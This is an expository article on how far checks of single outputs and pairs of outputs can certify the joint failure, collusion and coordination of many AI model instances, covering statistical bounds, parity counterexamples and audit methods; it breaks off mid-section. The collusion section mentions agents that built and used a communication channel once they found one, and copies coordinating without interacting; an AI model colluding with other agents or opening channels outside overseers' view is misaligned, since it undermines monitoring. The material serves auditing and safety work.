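# What checks of single outputs and pairs of outputs can certify about the joint behaviour of AI models

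## Single outputs, pairs of outputs and the whole set

Developers, outside auditors and regulators judge an AI model mostly by its outputs, such as answers, code and actions taken through software tools. Most evaluations score these outputs one at a time and report a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Some look at outputs two at a time, for instance to see how often two models fail on the same question. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, or link several models into one system, and some harms depend on joint behaviour, which is what the whole set of outputs does together. For example, when one model misreads a scan, a second can catch the mistake, unless every model in use misreads the same scan. Checks of single outputs and of pairs reveal only part of this joint behaviour.

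### What an audit of outputs measures

An audit tests an AI model against a stated question and is often done by someone outside the company that built the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats auditing as an estimation problem, in which the auditor picks a property to measure, queries the model and computes an estimate from the responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs, and white-box access as access to the model's weights, architecture and internal activations. Outside parties often get only black-box access, so their audits depend on what outputs can show.

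Goyal and colleagues study, among other properties, the fairness gap of a classifier, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. A single query cannot reveal a difference of averages, so their simulated auditors used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. These estimates still do not measure joint behaviour, because they depend only on how often each answer occurs in each group and not on which answers occur together. Shuffling the responses within each group would leave the averages unchanged.

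Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use a simplification common in research on safe outputs. They sort all possible outputs into safe and unsafe, and define a model's risk as the probability that it produces an unsafe one. They acknowledge that this leaves out harms that arise from multiple interactions. They also show that inspecting a single output can fail to reveal that it is unsafe. In their example, one of three pictures of a horse in a meadow contains a hidden credit card number, and provably no examination of that picture alone can find it.

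Probability theory separates the levels of description. The *marginal* of an output is its own distribution, ignoring all the others; for a pass/fail result it is simply the failure rate. The *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of results across the whole set. A single-output check estimates a marginal. A pairwise check looks at outputs two at a time and estimates the joint distribution of each pair. (It is not the same thing as asking a judge which of two answers is better.)

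For two models that answer the same questions, four things can happen on each question: both fail, only one or only the other fails, or neither does. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an unreviewed preprint by independent researchers, call the counts of these four cases a co-failure table. The usual measure of correlation in such a table is the phi coefficient. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two failure rates and p₁₂ for the share of questions on which both models fail. Then

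φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

The numerator of φ is the rate at which both models fail minus the rate expected if their failures were independent. Two models that each fail on 10% of questions would, if independent, both fail on 1% of them. If they both fail on 5%, φ is 0.04 / 0.09, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means the two models fail on exactly the same questions, and a negative value means they fail together less often than they would if independent.

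The maximum value of φ depends on how often each model fails. If one model fails on 10% of questions and the other on 1%, φ cannot exceed about 0.30, even when every failure of the better model coincides with a failure of the worse. φ is undefined when one of the two models never fails. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, compared 761 pairs of AI-written programs in different programming languages, and φ was undefined for 615 of those pairs because at least one program never failed.

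### Why outputs vary together

Outputs are *correlated* when they vary together for any reason, and *coordinated* when they do so because the agents producing them aim at a common result. An agent here is a model that acts over several steps, usually with tools. At least three mechanisms can produce the same pattern of agreement.

One cause of joint failures is a shared weakness. Ron and colleagues used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had separately written the same missile-interception program. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed an initial screen, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Communication isn't needed to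 explain the excess, because many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Two copies of one model share a policy, which is the rule by which the model turns what it sees into what it does. Given the same input, they will tend to make the same choice, and that choice may be sensible for either copy alone. If a thousand copies each pick a server for a heavy job and all pick the same one, the server goes down, even though no copy has made an error that a single-output check would flag. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which agents need to make a random choice as a group and common inputs interfere.

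Agents can also communicate, by direct messages or through any file or web page that they can all write to. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts one of the agent incidents of 2026 with earlier experiments, in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error converged on collusive strategies with no channel between them. In the incident, the agents built and used a channel once they had found one. The pricing programs do not fit neatly into any of the three mechanisms, since they sent no messages but did adjust to one another over many rounds. Coordination evidently does not require a channel, and copies of one model might even coordinate without interacting, if each works out what the others will choose and deliberately picks the same.

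Output data alone often cannot separate these cases. Two agents might each answer "yes" half the time and always agree because both misread the same half of the questions, because both follow a sound rule that depends on a detail in their shared prompt, or because one sends its answer to the other. All three explanations imply the same joint distribution, so collecting more answers under the same conditions will not help tell them apart. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring, because shared training data, similar architectures or a common environment can produce false signs of coordination.

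Definitions of collusion raise the same difficulty. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports a common definition with three components: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at someone else's expense. An auditor might infer the benefit from the outcomes. But agreement and intention concern how the models produced the outputs, so evidence for them has to come from message logs, the models' internals, or experiments that test whether the agreement persists after swapping a model, varying the prompt or closing a channel.

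### Three outputs that look random in pairs

An auditor cannot work out how often a set of outputs fails together by checking every pair, even if the causes of failure are set aside. Outputs are *pairwise independent* if every two of them are independent. They are *mutually independent* if the probability of every combination, of whatever size, is the product of the single probabilities. Mutual independence implies pairwise independence, but outputs can be pairwise independent without being mutually independent.

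Three yes/no outputs are enough to show it. Let A and B be two independent tosses of a fair coin, with "yes" for heads, and let C be "yes" exactly when A and B differ. Only four patterns can occur, each with probability 1/4:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

Each column contains "yes" twice and "no" twice, so each output looks like a fair coin. Any two columns contain each of the four possible combinations once, so every pair looks like two independent coins, with φ equal to zero. Yet any two outputs determine the third. Three mutually independent coins would produce eight patterns, but four never appear here. Textbooks usually credit the example to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, although Georg Bohlmann had already published one of this kind in 1908.

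How much this matters to an auditor depends on which joint quantity they need to know. One is the *all-fail rate*, the probability that every member of a set fails on the same input. It matters when one good output is enough, as with a backup system or a second reviewer. Another is the probability that at least k of n instances misbehave at once, which matters when outputs are put to a vote or when damage grows with the number of bad actions. In the voting scheme that Ron and colleagues tested, for example, a group of three programs fails on an input when at least two of its members do.

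Now read "yes" as "fails", and compare the rule above with its opposite, under which C fails exactly when A and B agree:

| | C fails when A and B differ | Three independent outputs | C fails when A and B agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given output fails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two given outputs both fail | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three fail | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| At least two of three fail | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

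No check of single outputs or pairs can distinguish these columns, however much data the auditor collects. Yet across them, the all-fail rate rises from 0 to 1/4, while the failure rate of a majority vote falls from 3/4 to 1/4. The arrangement is artificial, and nobody has suggested that deployed models follow it, but it shows that pairwise independence does not prove that using more models is safer. A similar parity rule extends the example to larger sets.

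The gap also appears in ordinary reliability calculations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses a vote among three copies of an agent, where the chance that at least two fail depends on their joint failure distribution. The paper assumes that some fraction of failures has a shared cause that makes all three agents fail at once, and that the rest are independent. If three agents each fail one time in ten, independently, at least two fail together 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, the figure is about 5.8%. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate how often a two-of-three vote would fail from observed failure rates and an observed φ, but warn that these inputs do not determine the answer because they do not determine how often all three succeed together.

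### What a clean test certifies

Certifying something about a model means stating a bound on a named quantity that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as the bound, the assumptions behind it, and a scope, meaning the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents under which the testers obtained the bound. Because the scope includes the model versions, a certificate no longer applies once a model is upgraded.

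The simplest certificate comes from a test in which nothing went wrong. If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run implausible. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the exact formula for small drug trials and cautioned against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no patient in a small sample was harmed. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint by an independent researcher, applies the formula to AI systems. It takes 29 clean trials to bound a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Srivastava notes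 that "a bound is not a measurement". After 299 clean trials, the true rate could be zero or 0.9%.

Public test sets are large enough for the middle of that range. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, another preprint, notes that AdvBench, a collection of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content, exceeds the 299 needed for a 1% rate. Kaur adds that inferring deployment behaviour from a test also requires test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts tested. The trials must also be approximately independent, since the formula multiplies their probabilities. If 299 prompts all amount to the same question, they count as one trial, and a clean result bounds the failure rate only below 95%.

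Even when every assumption holds, the test certifies only the failure rate of a single output. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each misbehave on 1% of inputs. In one deployment the copies misbehave independently, so about ten misbehave on a typical input and all thousand essentially never do. In another, the same 1% of inputs set off every copy. A test that scores one output on each of 299 fresh inputs is equally likely to find no misbehaviour in either deployment. The certificate does limit how often all the copies fail together, since that cannot happen more often than one copy fails, but the rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1%. It may not limit how often smaller groups fail together. If a different ten copies misbehaved on each input, each copy's failure rate would still be 1%, but at least ten copies would misbehave every time.

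## Mathematical limits of checking outputs singly or in pairs

A clean test leaves some uncertainty because the number of trials is small, and this uncertainty shrinks as testers run more trials. Checking outputs only singly or in pairs leaves further uncertainty that no amount of data removes. To isolate this second kind, suppose an auditor has unlimited data and knows every failure rate exactly, and perhaps also the joint distribution of every pair.

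Counting the unknowns shows roughly how much these checks miss. A set of k pass/fail outputs has 2ᵏ possible patterns of results, whose probabilities sum to 1, so it takes 2ᵏ − 1 numbers to describe the joint distribution. Single-output checks supply k of these numbers and pairwise checks supply another k(k − 1)/2. Together they supply all three numbers for two outputs, but only 55 of 1,023 for ten outputs and 210 of 1,048,575 for twenty.

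### Parity rules for any number of outputs

The three-output example, in which every pair looks like two independent coins, extends to any number of outputs. Suppose the number of failures among k outputs is always even, and all 2ᵏ⁻¹ patterns with an even number of failures are equally likely. For any combination of results for k − 1 of the outputs, exactly one result for the remaining output makes the count even. Each such combination therefore has probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, just as it would if the k − 1 outputs were independent fair coins. But all k outputs together are not independent, since any k − 1 of them determine the last.

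An auditor who tested ten such outputs in every possible group of nine would therefore find each group indistinguishable from coin tosses. Cryptographers use the same construction to share a secret. To split one bit among ten people, a dealer gives nine of them random bits and picks the tenth bit so that the sum of all ten is even if the secret is 0 and odd if it is 1. The ten people can work out the secret by adding their bits together, but any nine of them learn nothing about it from pooling theirs.

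This also works for failure rates other than one half. In any joint distribution where all 2ᵏ patterns can occur, we can add a small amount to the probability of every pattern with an even number of failures and subtract the same amount from every pattern with an odd number. The joint distribution of any k − 1 or fewer outputs stays the same. Each probability in it is a sum over the patterns that agree on those outputs, and half of these patterns are even and half odd, so the changes cancel.

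How much this matters depends on the joint quantity of interest. If ten outputs follow the even rule, all ten fail on 1 input in 512. Under the odd rule, which requires an odd number of failures, they never all fail, and under independence they would all fail on 1 input in 1,024. These differences are small in absolute terms. But the chance that an odd number of outputs fail is 0 under the even rule, 1 under the odd rule and 1/2 under independence, so knowing the joint behaviour of every group of nine doesn't narrow it down at all.

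### Bounds from single failure rates

Suppose the auditor knows only how reliable each component of a system is. Write r₁, …, r_m for the success rates of m components. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which date from the mid-twentieth century, give the full range for the probability that all of them succeed:

max(0, r₁ + … + r_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(r₁, …, r_m)

The upper bound holds because the components cannot all succeed together more often than the least reliable one succeeds. The lower bound is reached when no two components fail on the same task, so their failure rates add up.

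Suppose a system succeeds only when all four of its components do, and each component succeeds on 75% of tasks. The lower bound on the system's success rate is 3 − 3 = 0. The rate is 0 when the tasks fall into four equal groups and each component fails on a different group, because one of the components then fails on each task. If all four fail on the same group, the system succeeds 75% of the time. Multiplying the four rates, which assumes that the failures are independent, gives 32%.

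Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the guaranteed joint reliability of m components is zero whenever their average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m. Ten components must therefore average more than 90% before single-component checks guarantee anything about the whole. A thousand must average more than 99.9%, so a thousand copies that each work 99% of the time have no guaranteed joint reliability.

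The same bounds apply with "fail" in place of "succeed". The four components above all fail together on between 0% and 25% of tasks. If their failures were independent, the rate would be 0.4%.

Whether dependence helps or hurts depends on how the components are arranged. In a chain, every component must succeed. With a backup, the system fails only if every component fails. Let C be the covariance of the two results, which is the numerator of φ. For two components,

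P(both succeed) = r₁r₂ + C

P(both fail) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + C

When C is positive, a chain is more reliable than it would be under independence, and a backup is less reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues emphasize the backup case because people who add a second model as a reviewer rely on the two models not failing together.

### What pairs add

The *identified set* of a joint quantity is the range of values it could still take given what was measured, even with unlimited data. If only individual failure rates are measured, the ends of this range are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Measuring how often pairs fail together narrows the range.

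Bhardwaj and colleagues work through a case with three components. Each succeeds with probability r = 0.6, and any two succeed together with probability q = 0.465. Let t be the unknown probability that all three succeed. The other patterns follow from t:

- two given components succeed and the third fails with probability q − t
- one given component succeeds and the other two fail with probability r − 2q + t
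- all three fail with probability 1 − 3r + 3q − t

None of these can be negative. The first line requires t ≤ q, the second requires t ≥ 2q − r, and the third adds nothing here. So the all-success rate can be anything from 0.330 to 0.465. The full distributions at the two ends look quite different:

| | Lowest all-success rate | Gaussian copula | Highest all-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.465 |
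| Exactly two succeed | 0.404 | 0.219 | 0 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0 | 0.185 | 0.404 |
| All three fail | 0.265 | 0.204 | 0.130 |

The middle column shows the result when an analyst uses a model to fill in what the single and pairwise data leave undetermined. A *copula* is a function that joins given marginals into a joint distribution. The Gaussian copula treats each component as having a hidden, normally distributed score, and the component succeeds when its score passes a threshold. Given the marginals, the correlations between pairs of scores determine the rest of the joint distribution, so an analyst who matches them to the measured pairs gets a single answer, 0.392. The answer is this precise because the analyst assumed normal scores. If the true distribution is the one on the left, the analyst will get 0.392 even with unlimited single and pairwise data, when the true value is 0.330,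 and nothing in those data will reveal the mistake.

For larger sets, a computer can find the ends of the range by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The program treats the 2ᵐ pattern probabilities as unknowns and finds the smallest and largest all-success rates consistent with every measured rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that both ends are attainable, so no other analysis of the same measurements could give a narrower range. Measuring larger groups can narrow this range but never widen it. With four components, measuring singles and pairs gives 10 of the 15 numbers needed to determine the joint distribution, and adding triples brings the total to 14. The number of unknowns doubles with each added component, so the exact calculation is practical only for small systems.

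The sign of the pairwise correlations does not always show whether the true risk is above or below the figure calculated by assuming independence. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026), a preprint, gives an example. Li studies agents that handle network attacks in stages, such as classifying the traffic and then naming the attack, and asks how often at least one stage fails. With only two stages, a positive correlation between failures always makes this risk smaller than it would be under independence.

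With three stages it may not. Let each stage fail half the time, and let any two fail together 27% of the time, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.08. Independent stages would produce at least one failure on 87.5% of inputs. Li constructs two distributions that fit these figures:

| Number of stages that fail | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 0.69 |
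| Exactly two | 0.69 | 0 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| At least one | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The risk is 0.73 in distribution A and 0.96 in distribution B, compared with 0.875 for independent stages. By the same non-negativity conditions as before, these two values are the ends of the identified set. So a chain can be less reliable than one with independent stages even when every pair of its stages is positively correlated.

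This qualifies a remark by Bhardwaj and colleagues that, in a chain, dependence "only helps". Their formula for longer chains contains the covariance between one stage's success and the joint success of all later stages. In distribution B, that covariance is negative even though every pairwise covariance is positive. Li did not test the three-stage result on a real system, and the experiments in the preprint use two stages, where pairs determine the risk completely.

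### A rare common shock

The all-fail rate limits the accuracy of some methods of combining models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, another preprint, Chen (2026) considers any method that passes on one model's answer, such as a majority vote or a router that picks a model for each question. If every model is wrong, the method's answer is wrong too, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the all-fail rate. Developers often use the average correlation between pairs of models to decide whether combining them is worthwhile, but Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine this limit.

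The proof needs only three models and some algebra. Let q₀, q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that exactly zero, one, two or three of them are wrong, and treat the models alike. Then

error rate of each model = (q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃) / 3

rate at which two given models are both wrong = (q₂ + 3q₃) / 3

These two equations, and the requirement that the four probabilities sum to 1, leave one probability free. With an error rate of 1/2 and a pair rate of 1/4, both parity rules for three outputs satisfy the equations, but one gives an all-fail rate of zero and the other gives 1/4. Adding models that err independently extends the proof to larger pools. Chen does not claim credit for the mathematics, which statisticians have long known.

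Parity rules are contrived, but Chen also analyses a more plausible way for pairs to mislead. A *common shock* is a rare condition that makes all members of a set fail at once. For models it might be an ambiguous instruction, an error in shared training data or an attack that works on every copy. Let the shock occur with probability s, and let each of n models otherwise fail independently with probability a. Then

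failure rate of each model: p = s + (1 − s)a

all-fail rate: s + (1 − s)aⁿ

correlation of any two models: φ = s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s))

The last line is a simplified form of Chen's formula. When shocks and failures are both rare, φ is close to s/p, the share of each model's failures that the shock causes.

Suppose 1,000 instances each fail on 1% of inputs, and a shared shock makes all of them fail on 1 input in 100,000. To keep its overall failure rate at 1%, each instance must fail on 0.999% of the other inputs. If those other failures are independent, any two instances fail together on 1.098 inputs in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if there were no shock. The correlation between their failures is 0.00099.

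With the shock, all the instances fail together on 1 input in 100,000, even though the correlation is only 0.001, which most people would treat as zero. An operator who sends a million inputs to all the instances should expect about ten total failures. If the instances were mutually independent, they would all fail on the same input with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is practically never.

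A Gaussian copula calibrated to the same failure rate and pairwise correlation still underestimates the all-fail rate, putting it at roughly 10⁻²⁵⁰. In that model the instances share a hidden factor, but each keeps some chance of succeeding however bad the factor is on a given input, so with enough instances at least one almost certainly succeeds. A common shock makes every instance fail. Chen proves that the Gaussian prediction is exact for two models and falls towards zero as the pool grows, while the true all-fail rate never falls below s. In Chen's simulations with a Clayton copula, which gives joint failures more weight, the Gaussian model's error stayed bounded. The unbounded error comes from the positive probability of a common shock.

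### How much pairs can rule out

Pairwise data still rule out a great deal. Suppose that every pair among n outputs is exactly independent, and that each output fails with probability p. The number of failures N then has mean np and variance np(1 − p), because a variance depends only on singles and pairs. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any quantity can exceed its mean by λ or more:

P(N ≥ mean + λ) ≤ variance / (variance + λ²)

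All n outputs fail when N exceeds its mean by n(1 − p). Substituting this for λ and simplifying gives

all-fail rate ≤ p / (p + n(1 − p))

For 1,000 instances with p = 0.01, the cap is 0.01/990.01, or about 1 in 99,000. Single-output checks alone would allow 1 in 100, so pairwise independence lowers the cap about a thousandfold. The cap is still far higher than the probability under mutual independence, which is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

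The cap is also close to the best possible. Suppose that on 99% of inputs exactly ten of the thousand instances fail, on just under 1% exactly nine fail, and on 1 in 99,100 all thousand fail, with the failing instances chosen at random each time. Each instance then fails on exactly 1% of inputs. Any two fail together on exactly 1 input in 10,000, as independent instances would, so no pairwise check could reveal that all thousand sometimes fail together.

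The table compares this with another joint event, the failure of at least 100 instances on the same input:

| What is known about the 1,000 instances | All fail | At least 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails on 1% of inputs | at most 1% | at most 10% |
| Also, every pair is independent | at most 0.001% | at most 0.12% |
| Also, all are mutually independent | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻⁶⁰ |

Pairwise independence also gives a simpler cap of p² on the all-fail rate, because the outputs cannot all fail more often than any two of them fail together. With p = 0.01, this cap is at least as tight as Cantelli's for sets of up to 101 outputs. For three outputs, it allows an all-fail rate of up to 1 in 10,000, whereas mutual independence would give 1 in a million.

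The argument also works with a measured correlation in place of exact pairwise independence, which is a strong condition. If the average correlation between pairs is φ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)φ, and for rare failures the cap becomes approximately p(φ + 1/n). In the common-shock example, this gives about 2 in 100,000, twice the true rate. As the number of instances grows, the cap falls towards s, so for very large sets a common shock is the worst case for a given failure rate and correlation.

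The cap is sensitive to small errors in φ. If the average correlation were 0.01 instead of zero, the cap for 1,000 instances would rise from about 1 in 99,000 to about 1 in 9,000. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero for a single pair takes tens of thousands of inputs.

### Questions that simple checks can settle

Single-output checks are enough to answer some questions about a whole set of outputs. The expected number of failures is the sum of the single failure rates, even when the failures depend on one another. If each failure does a fixed amount of damage and the damage adds up, these rates also determine the expected loss. Single-output checks do not determine the expected loss when damage grows faster than the number of failures, as when a service can survive ten crashed copies but not five hundred.

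Pairs of outputs determine how much the number of failures varies. If 1,000 copies each fail 1% of the time, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when the copies are independent and about 32 when the average correlation between their failures is 0.1. Pairs are therefore enough to find the typical swings in a total or the uncertainty of an average score.

Single checks can also be enough when even one failure is unacceptable. The *union bound* caps the probability of at least one failure at the sum of the individual failure rates, however the failures depend on each other. If each of 1,000 copies fails on one input in a million, at most 0.1% of inputs cause any copy to fail. The bound is useful when the sum is small, but it gives no information once the sum reaches 1.

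Li tightens this bound using the overlaps between pairs. The method links the stages so that every stage can be reached from every other and there are no loops, which takes K − 1 links for K stages. It then adds up the failure rates and subtracts, for each link, the rate at which its two stages fail together. The result is still an upper bound. In the three-stage example it is 1.5 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.96, which equals the worst case.

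With three or more stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair from the summed failure rates gives only a lower bound on the risk, because it subtracts failures shared by three or more stages too many times. In the example it gives 1.5 − 3 × 0.27 = 0.69, below the lowest possible risk of 0.73. If three stages always failed on the same inputs, it would give a risk of zero however often they failed. An operator who used the result as an upper bound would understate the risk.

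Pairwise distributions can also determine the whole joint distribution if the auditor knows that it belongs to a suitable family, such as Gaussian copulas or Markov chains. In a Markov chain, each output depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it, so the joint distributions of neighbouring outputs determine the rest. But pairwise data cannot show that the joint distribution belongs to the assumed family. Under the parity rule, every pair looks independent, so an auditor who assumed either family would wrongly conclude that all the outputs are jointly independent.

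### Testing for collusion with one seller's records

Under strong assumptions, an auditor can test for collusion, one kind of joint behaviour, by looking at a single agent. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) considers sellers that set prices by algorithm. Its goal is for a regulator to check a seller for collusion using only the data that the seller's own algorithm collects, without needing messages between sellers or access to competitors' systems.

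The test relies on the fact that a seller in a price-fixing arrangement passes up profit in the short run. Suppose two sellers each have costs of $6 per item, charge $10, and split 100 customers evenly, so each earns $200. If one cut its price to $9 while the other stayed at $10, it would win all 100 customers and earn $300. A seller that keeps charging $10 in these conditions is forgoing $100 in short-run profit, perhaps because it expects retaliation or because its algorithm has learned not to compete.

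The auditor measures this through *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller used, the auditor works out how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on all those occasions, given what competitors and customers did at the time. A seller passes if this missed profit, averaged over time, is close to zero. The auditor has to make the comparison separately for each price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), the sequel, shows that a weaker test, which compares the seller's record with the best single price for the whole period, would pass algorithms that a competitor can manipulate into charging high prices.

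The method is consistent with the limits on what single outputs reveal. A seller's sales depend on its competitors' prices, so its records already contain information about the other sellers. The regulator also doesn't try to reconstruct the joint distribution of prices. If every seller passes, game theory implies that their prices are close to a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution in which no seller could gain by changing only its own pricing.

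The test depends on several assumptions:

- The seller's records must show the probability with which the algorithm chose each price, as well as the price and the resulting sales. Otherwise the auditor cannot estimate what another price would have earned.
- In the 2024 version, the algorithm must give every possible price some chance of being used. The sequel relaxes this by assuming the highest regret that is compatible with the data.
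- The auditor has to know the seller's costs or infer them. The sequel shows that a seller can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the example, $10 would look like a competitive price if the item cost almost $10 to supply. A regulator can respond by limiting the costs it will accept to a plausible range.
- Collusion has to mean that sellers pass up profitable price cuts. The test does not show whether anyone agreed to anything.

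Few outputs of AI models come with a measure, like profit, that shows when an agent is acting against its own interest. For instance, the copies that all choose the same server might each be making the best choice possible with the information they have.

### Safe parts that form an unsafe whole

Other proofs, which concern what a system can do at all rather than probabilities, show that components that are each safe can be unsafe in combination.

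The preprint *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for how capabilities combine. A rule can require several capabilities at once. Suppose a forbidden goal requires two capabilities, and each of two agents has one of them. For example, one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while the other can send email but can't see the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera's counterexample consists of only the two capabilities and the goal.

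Spera writes that such a failure cannot arise in "pairwise" models, meaning diagrams in which each capability on its own unlocks the next. A pairwise check is different. It tests two agents together, and would find the problem in this example. But the example extends to larger groups, as parity does. If the goal requires k capabilities and each of k agents has a different one, then every group of k − 1 agents is safe and the full group is not.

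When designers can list every capability and every rule, a short program can find everything a given combination of agents makes possible. It starts from the agents' capabilities, applies every rule whose requirements are met, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera gives an efficient version, for which the company behind the work has a provisional patent. The method misses anything that depends on an unlisted rule, and nobody has a complete list of rules for a general-purpose language model that can write its own code.

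Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that checking even one agent is impossible in general. They consider an agent that can run any program, and call it unsafe if it ever runs one that behaves like a known dangerous program. Such an agent could start a harmless program and run the dangerous one only if the harmless one finishes. Predicting whether this agent is unsafe requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs.

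With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method for answering it is known. Franco and Gershenson also state that agents proved safe on their own can be unsafe in a group. They prove that for some individual agents, no algorithm can tell for every input whether it leads to unsafe behaviour, and that for any fixed input, no algorithm can tell for every agent whether that input leads to unsafe behaviour. Both proofs rely on agents whose tools can carry out unrestricted computation, so they leave open whether a developer can verify a more restricted agent.

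In these proofs, a single counterexample refutes the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, so component tests alone cannot guarantee that a system is safe. But it doesn't show how often real systems fail in this way, which a company needs to know when deciding how much joint testing to pay for. Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the mathematics is not new. Security engineers have long known that an attacker can combine harmless-looking permissions into a harmful one.

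Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). Such steps are the precondition for a joint failure, but they are also a normal part of useful work. Issuing a travel itinerary, for example, requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The figure therefore does not measure how often a combination of safe agents reaches a forbidden goal.

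The same gap appears in *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), which proves that a decision can be safe against either of two kinds of data error alone but unsafe when both occur. The paper does not measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

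## Statistical tools for testing and bounding joint behaviour

Data on single outputs and pairs usually leave a range of possible joint failure rates. To narrow that range, an auditor has to observe larger groups or make assumptions about them. The statistical tools for this differ in how many of the models the auditor has to run together.

### Counting the joint event

An auditor who can run the whole set of models on the same inputs can score each input 1 if the joint event happened, for instance if every model failed, and 0 if it did not. These scores have the same form as the results of an ordinary single-output test. The auditor doesn't need to work out the models' joint distribution, because each score already reflects how their failures depend on one another.

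The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, turns such a count into upper and lower bounds on the event's true rate. If the event happened on x of n inputs, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a count of x or lower would have a 5% probability. With x = 0, this equals the earlier bound for a clean test, which is 1% for 299 inputs. One occurrence in 299 raises it to about 1.6%. The lower bound works the same way, using the probability of a count of x or higher. Each bound holds at least 95% of the time for every sample size and true rate, provided that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

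Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four instances of one model on 717 retail and financial tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The exact lower bound on the rate at which all four succeed is about 50%.

Direct counting takes many outputs when the event is rare. To bound the all-fail rate of 1,000 instances below 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 inputs without a total failure. Every instance has to process every input, so the test requires about 300 million outputs.

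The bound also assumes that each row in the table of passes and fails comes from a real joint run. The data cannot confirm this, because a table assembled from separate tests would look the same. Software by Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore uses the direct count only if the operator declares that the whole system ran on every task. An operator who forgets to declare this gets a weaker bound that is still valid, but an incorrect declaration makes the bound invalid.

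Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume that the auditor fixed the number of inputs in advance. Operators often watch a running success rate and stop when it looks good, which makes a false certificate more likely. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test for this case, which works like a series of bets that the system's success rate exceeds a threshold p₀. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each task, multiplies it by

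1 + λ(y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ sets the size of the bet. The system earns its certificate when the wealth reaches 20. If the chance of success never exceeds p₀, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. In simulations of 8,000 sequences with a true success rate equal to p₀, at most 4.7% of the sequences led to a false certificate.

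The chance of success on each task, given all earlier results, must stay at or below p₀, which is a stronger condition than a low average success rate. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a system succeeds on every task or fails on every task. Its average success rate is 50%, but with p₀ = 0.5 and λ = 1, eight successes in a row are enough for a certificate, so the system would get a certificate half the time.

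### Bounding the joint rate from tests of subsets

Sometimes nobody has run the whole set together, perhaps because different teams tested different pairs or triples. If the auditor knew the rates for these subsets exactly, the linear program described earlier would find the identified set. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt it to limited data:

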